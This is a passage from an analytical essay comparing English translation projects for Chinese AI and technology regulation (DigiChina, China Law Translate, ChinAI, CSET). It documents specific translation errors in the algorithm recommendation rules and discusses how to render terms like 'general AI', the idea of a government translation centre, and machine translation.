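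Sheehan traces corporate influence on China's deepfake rules by reading their wording closely. The rules use the term "deep synthesis", which the technology company Tencent promoted because "deepfakes" had become politically toxic. DigiChina and China Law Translate both kept "deep synthesis" in their English versions. A smoother translation might have said "deepfakes" and removed this evidence of Tencent's influence.

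The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", as Sheehan points out. DigiChina's translation of the draft generative AI rules encourages "secure and reliable" software, while China Law Translate's translation of the final rules has "safe and reliable". A researcher who searches English translations for signs that China cares about AI safety will therefore get different results depending on the translator. Checking the Chinese term may not resolve the ambiguity either, because Carnegie says that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control before late 2022.

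The later actions of companies and regulators are better evidence than any of these texts. Carnegie found that the recommendation rules had pushed platforms to let users switch off personalised suggestions, but that the duty to "actively transmit positive energy" was too vague to enforce. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with either the view that the rules are meaningless or the fear in April 2023 that they would stifle the industry.

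## How DigiChina compares with other translation projects

Writers who cite DigiChina's translation of the AIDP often use other projects' translations for other Chinese documents. The usual alternatives are China Law Translate and CSET's translation programme, while the ChinAI newsletter covers Chinese debate about AI. The four projects overlap, but their founders intended them for different readers.

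| | DigiChina | China Law Translate | ChinAI | CSET translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Graham Webster, Stanford | Jeremy Daum, Yale | Jeffrey Ding, George Washington University | Ben Murphy, translation manager |
| Start | 2017 | 2013 | About 2018 | CSET opened in 2019 |
| Funding | Grants, mainly from the Ford Foundation after 2019 | Volunteers' time; no known funder | Voluntary subscriptions | CSET's own budget, which began with a $55 million grant |
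| Material | Technology policy | Laws, regulations and court documents in all fields | Articles, blog posts and white papers on AI | Foreign documents on AI and related technology |
| Checking | Named translators and editors | Any reader could correct the text (as of 2015) | Ding; no known second reviewer | In-house team |
| Format | Web page, often with notes and the Chinese text | Web page with a view for comparing the Chinese | Newsletter with extracts and a link to the full translation | Full translations, with short summaries of related ones |
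| Access and reuse | Free; Stanford copyright notice | Free; "open-source" | Free, including for non-payers | Free; CSET also translates on request |
| Recent work | Analysis in December 2025; no known translation since 2023 | Laws from 2025 and 2026 | Issue 361 in June 2026 | A policy document from August 2025 |

### What each project is good for

Daum started China Law Translate because specialists kept translating the same laws separately and rarely shared the results. In a 2015 interview with China Law & Policy, *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?*, he called his motive "pure selfishness" because he used the translations constantly. There was a lot to translate, since China's revised Criminal Procedure Law had 290 articles and the courts, prosecutors and police had issued another 1,632 to go with it.

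The site split each document into single sentences, and any visitor could translate or correct one. It recorded every change so that an editor could undo vandalism. Daum said that he didn't guarantee accuracy, but that every reader could correct mistakes. However, only about 1 per cent of visitors had ever opened the translation tool. Volunteers could also leave a law half finished. An early notice on the site, quoted in The Living Library's *China Law Translate*, warned that some texts might be incomplete or "translated less than fluently".

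It isn't clear how much of this method is still used. The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China’s AI Industry* (2025) describes "open-source" translations and analysis but does not mention volunteers. "Open-source" suggests that others may reuse the texts, but the term alone does not give them a licence to do so.

China Law Translate's main advantage is the range of laws it covers. In 2015 its busiest pages included draft laws on domestic violence and counter-terrorism, which Daum thought few others would translate. Commercial services concentrated on business law and charged for access. China Law Translate's range also helps readers interested only in AI, because Chinese AI rules depend on other laws. The first article of the rules on recommendation algorithms lists China's cybersecurity, data security and privacy laws as the basis for the rules, so a lawyer would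 need to read those too.

ChinAI is much more personal. Ding told McKinsey that an issue usually includes a full translation of an article, government white paper or blog post that Ding enjoyed reading that week. Topics listed in Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* for spring 2026 included AI surveillance in Chinese universities and the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest model. This range makes ChinAI the best of the four projects for finding out what Chinese engineers, journalists and companies are arguing about. But it is a poor guide to what the government requires, and because it follows one person's reading, it is not a representative sample of Chinese opinion.

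CSET's programme is the most professional. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, where his jobs included linguist, analyst and translation manager (CSET, *Ben Murphy*). CSET's *Who We Are* says it translates significant foreign documents on AI for its own research and, on request, for others.

That purpose affects which documents CSET translates. In 2022, for example, it published translations of a Chinese state newspaper's series on 35 technologies that China depended on importing. The articles were four years old, but they were useful to anyone considering which exports to restrict. CSET's translations cover China's technological weaknesses and military purchases much more fully than how Chinese law treats ordinary internet users.

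CSET has also produced far more translations than DigiChina. It counted 357 original translations from Russia and China in its third-anniversary report, while DigiChina had produced more than 80 translations and analyses combined by 2020. CSET's pace may have slowed since then. It reported more than 25 translations for 2023, compared with an average of well over 100 a year in the earlier period, although it may have counted them differently in the two reports.

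DigiChina is most useful to readers who want a technology policy and an explanation of it in one place. Daum also writes explanations, including one of "picking quarrels", a vague offence that the authorities have used to detain activists. DigiChina's speciality is the forum, in which several experts comment on one document and sometimes disagree. A newcomer can learn from their comments what parts of the text are open to dispute, which is hard to tell from a translation alone.

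The projects also share people and refer readers to one another. Ding was a research fellow at CSET while writing an early issue, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, and a later issue recommended a series of CSET explainers on language models. Murphy and Helen Toner of CSET have both translated for DigiChina. On its page for the algorithm rules, DigiChina links to China Law Translate's "alternative translation" and thanks Daum for pointing out a parallel with an earlier regulation. Agreement between two of these projects is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their translators worked independently.

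### One article in two versions

China Law Translate and DigiChina both translated the algorithm rules, which have been in force since 1 March 2022. China Law Translate's version is dated 4 January 2022, the same day as the official web page it cites. Part of it survives in Longterm Wiki's *Algorithm Recommendation Provisions*. DigiChina's version came out six days after China Law Translate's, in Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

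Article 3 sets out who enforces the rules. Its first paragraph gives the internet regulator, the CAC, the job of coordinating the work nationally, alongside other central government departments. The second paragraph gives their local counterparts the same jobs in their own areas.

| Chinese (Article 3, second paragraph) | Literal meaning | DigiChina | China Law Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 统筹协调本行政区域内的算法推荐服务治理 | Coordinate the governance of these services within their own area | "overall coordination of nationwide algorithmic recommendation service governance" | "overall planning and coordinating the governance of algorithmic recommendation services" |
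| 地方电信、公安、市场监管等有关部门 | Local telecoms, police, market regulation and other departments | "The State Council telecommunications, public security, market regulation" departments | "relevant local departments such as for telecommunications, public security, and market regulation" |

DigiChina's version is wrong in both places, because the Chinese paragraph contains neither "nationwide" nor "State Council". Both terms appear in the previous paragraph, so the translator probably copied that paragraph's English and forgot to change them. A correction added to the page in February 2022 fixes only a wrong year in the last article.

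A policy reader would notice the difference, since a company with a problem in Shanghai would want to know whether it must deal with the city's regulators or with ministries in Beijing. DigiChina's translation implies that it must deal with the ministries. The translation also gives local offices a nationwide role "within their administrative areas", a contradiction that might prompt a careful reader to check the Chinese text further down the page.

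Article 12 contains another mistake, which is harder to spot. DigiChina translates the rules as encouraging platforms to use "content de-weighting", which sounds like pushing some posts down the rankings. The Chinese is 去重, the ordinary computing term for removing duplicates. The character 重 can mean "weight" or "repeat" depending on its pronunciation, and the translator evidently chose the wrong meaning. Somebody looking for evidence of censorship could quote this phrase in good faith, although the original provision is about not showing people the same thing repeatedly.

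China Law Translate's version is much less clear than DigiChina's in Article 2, which lists the types of algorithm that the rules cover. It translates 排序精选 as "sequence refinement" and 调度决策 as "schedule decision-making", while DigiChina has "ranking and selection" and "dispatching and decision-making". "Dispatching" matters because a later article protects workers whose tasks an algorithm assigns, such as delivery riders. A reader of China Law Translate's list might not realise that it includes the algorithms that assign their work.

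Article 3 refers to departments by their fields, such as "telecommunications", and DigiChina's introduction also helps by explaining that this one means the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It therefore seems sensible to read DigiChina for the explanation and compare both versions before quoting a sentence.

A bilingual layout would make such mistakes easier to find. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses one in its translation project, Interpret: China. Its translation of *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, an article about the same rules, puts each English paragraph next to the Chinese. DigiChina puts the whole Chinese text at the end, so a reader has to find the matching article of the rules before comparing the two versions.

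Mistakes can also spread when somebody copies a translation. The entry for *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* in AGORA, CSET's database of AI laws, opens with DigiChina's English, including its mismatched quotation marks. If the rest is also a copy, it probably repeats DigiChina's mistakes in Articles 3 and 12.

### "General AI" or AGI?

Some terms have no clearly right translation. The most important one in the current debate is 通用人工智能, which Luong's 2026 paper for the USCC translates as "general AI". The first two characters mean "general" or "general-purpose", and the other four mean "artificial intelligence".

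If a Chinese plan promises support for 通用人工智能, translating the term as "artificial general intelligence" makes the promise look like an argument for the USCC's "Manhattan Project-like program", whereas with "general-purpose AI" the promise could be about better software for factories and hospitals.

Luong prefers the second reading. The paper's glossary defines general AI as China's term for systems with broad abilities. It adds that general AI is about goals such as manufacturing productivity, whereas AGI is about rivalling human thought. That contrast is an interpretation of Chinese policy, but a reader could easily mistake it for part of the term's meaning.

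In a footnote, Luong gives two reasons for keeping the terms apart. The first, that the Chinese puts "general" before "artificial", is weak because Chinese writers use the same six characters to translate the English term AGI. The second is better. It is based on how Chinese documents use the term, for which Luong cites a 2022 CSET report by William Hannas and colleagues. But Luong also accepts that such systems may be comparable to humans "in some or all domains". The USCC's definition of AGI, which the paper repeats, is stricter because it also requires a system to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The two terms therefore differ, but the most capable systems covered by the footnote would come close to AGI.

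A translator can't settle this from the term alone. The rest of the document may help, for example if it discusses human-level intelligence or lists industrial uses. If it doesn't, the safest choice is to print the Chinese term beside the English.

The title of the 2022 CSET report puts "General" in quotation marks before "Artificial Intelligence", which keeps the Chinese word order and signals that the word needs care. DigiChina, China Law Translate and ChinAI have no known policy on the term, and translators working for the same project may well choose differently. The number of mentions of "AGI" in English translations therefore partly reflects translators' preferences, which makes it an imperfect measure of China's ambitions.

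### Which translations people use now

China Law Translate is still a standard reference for new laws. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) link to its translation of the Ethnic Unity Law, alongside the Chinese text, in the first sentence of *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, a ChinaTalk essay on how China might use AI to enforce the law. The law requires schools to teach in Mandarin and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature, also refers readers to China Law Translate for a public security law that China revised in 2025, on a page that includes NPC Observer's *Official Chinese Law Database Receives Major Upgrades*.

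CSET's translation of the government's August 2025 opinions on "AI Plus" has a similar role. Luong's paper and Kyle Chan's testimony to the House, both from spring 2026, cite it.

The algorithm rules offer some, but weak, evidence that the first translation of a document gets the citations. China Law Translate published its version six days before DigiChina, and Luong cited it in 2024. So did *China's approach to regulating recommendation algorithms*, an analysis on a website about AI regulation. *Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), a post on a translator's blog, still linked to it in September 2026. But a six-day lead can hardly have affected the choice of a link more than four years later, and AGORA used DigiChina's version.

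A simpler explanation is that people cite whichever project has translated the document they need. The Ethnic Unity Law is mainly about schools, families and minorities, which are outside DigiChina's usual subjects. The "AI Plus" opinions clearly fit those subjects, but DigiChina is not known to have translated them. In neither case did another project publish a translation before DigiChina did. Habit probably matters too, since Luong used to work at CSET, and a lawyer who already uses China Law Translate for criminal law will look there first for an AI regulation.

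### A government centre

All four projects depend on grants, donations or people with other jobs. Daum said in 2015 that he loved it when governments, universities and charities paid for reliable translations and shared them, but that they rarely did. Professional translation is expensive, and experts usually still have to review the result.

One proposed remedy is a public translation centre paid for by the US government. The CSET proposal that Luong mentioned to the USCC in 2024 would have put a centre for open sources outside the intelligence agencies. A bill, the Open Translation Center Authorization Act, would also create a centre for this kind of work.

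A government translation centre would be most useful for long or dull documents that nobody will translate for pleasure. Steady funding would also let it correct old translations, or add a notice when a final regulation replaces a draft. The main drawback is that officials would choose documents to suit the government's priorities, so a draft law on domestic violence might never be translated. Readers could also trust an official translation more than they should. The mistakes in DigiChina's translation of the algorithm rules are easy to demonstrate partly because an independent translation exists, so a government centre would be more useful as an addition to the present projects than as a replacement.

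### Machine translation

Cheap machine translation weakens the case for paying human translators. Of the four projects, ChinAI has discussed this most directly. Its 2024 issue *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* translates an article by a professional translator who found ChatGPT no more accurate than Google Translate, though useful for talking through a difficult phrase.

The article's best example is a research abstract that found "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak later. Both programs translated this into Chinese as meaning that there was some evidence, but to a researcher the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. The same mistake in a policy document could make readers take a doubtful claim as a finding.

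The author expected the best human translators to survive as a luxury service, like chefs in a world with McDonald's. Ding compared ChinAI to a small noodle shop that the locals love. Language models have improved a lot since 2024, so these examples are a poor guide to what they can do now. DigiChina and CSET have no known public position on the subject.

Human translators make mistakes too, and software could catch many of them. A current model, given the Chinese and English of Article 3, would very probably detect that "State Council" had no counterpart in the Chinese. Checking every published translation this way would cost almost nothing.

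Machine translation is less able to replace a text that people can cite. If every reader generates a new translation, two analysts may quote different English for the same sentence, with no named translator responsible for either version. Someone also has to find documents and judge which are worth reading, and Ding's subscribers pay mostly for that.

Chatbots can also mix translation with opinion. Cowhig asked ChatGPT about the dangers of malfunctioning AI in China and the United States, and posted the answer. The answer translates the phrase 运行失控, from a Chinese government document, as "loss of control during operation", and treats the document as evidence that Beijing is thinking about the problem Cowhig raised. The translation is accurate, but "loss of control" could mean anything from a program that crashes to one that escapes human supervision, and a reader would need the whole document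 to know which it means.
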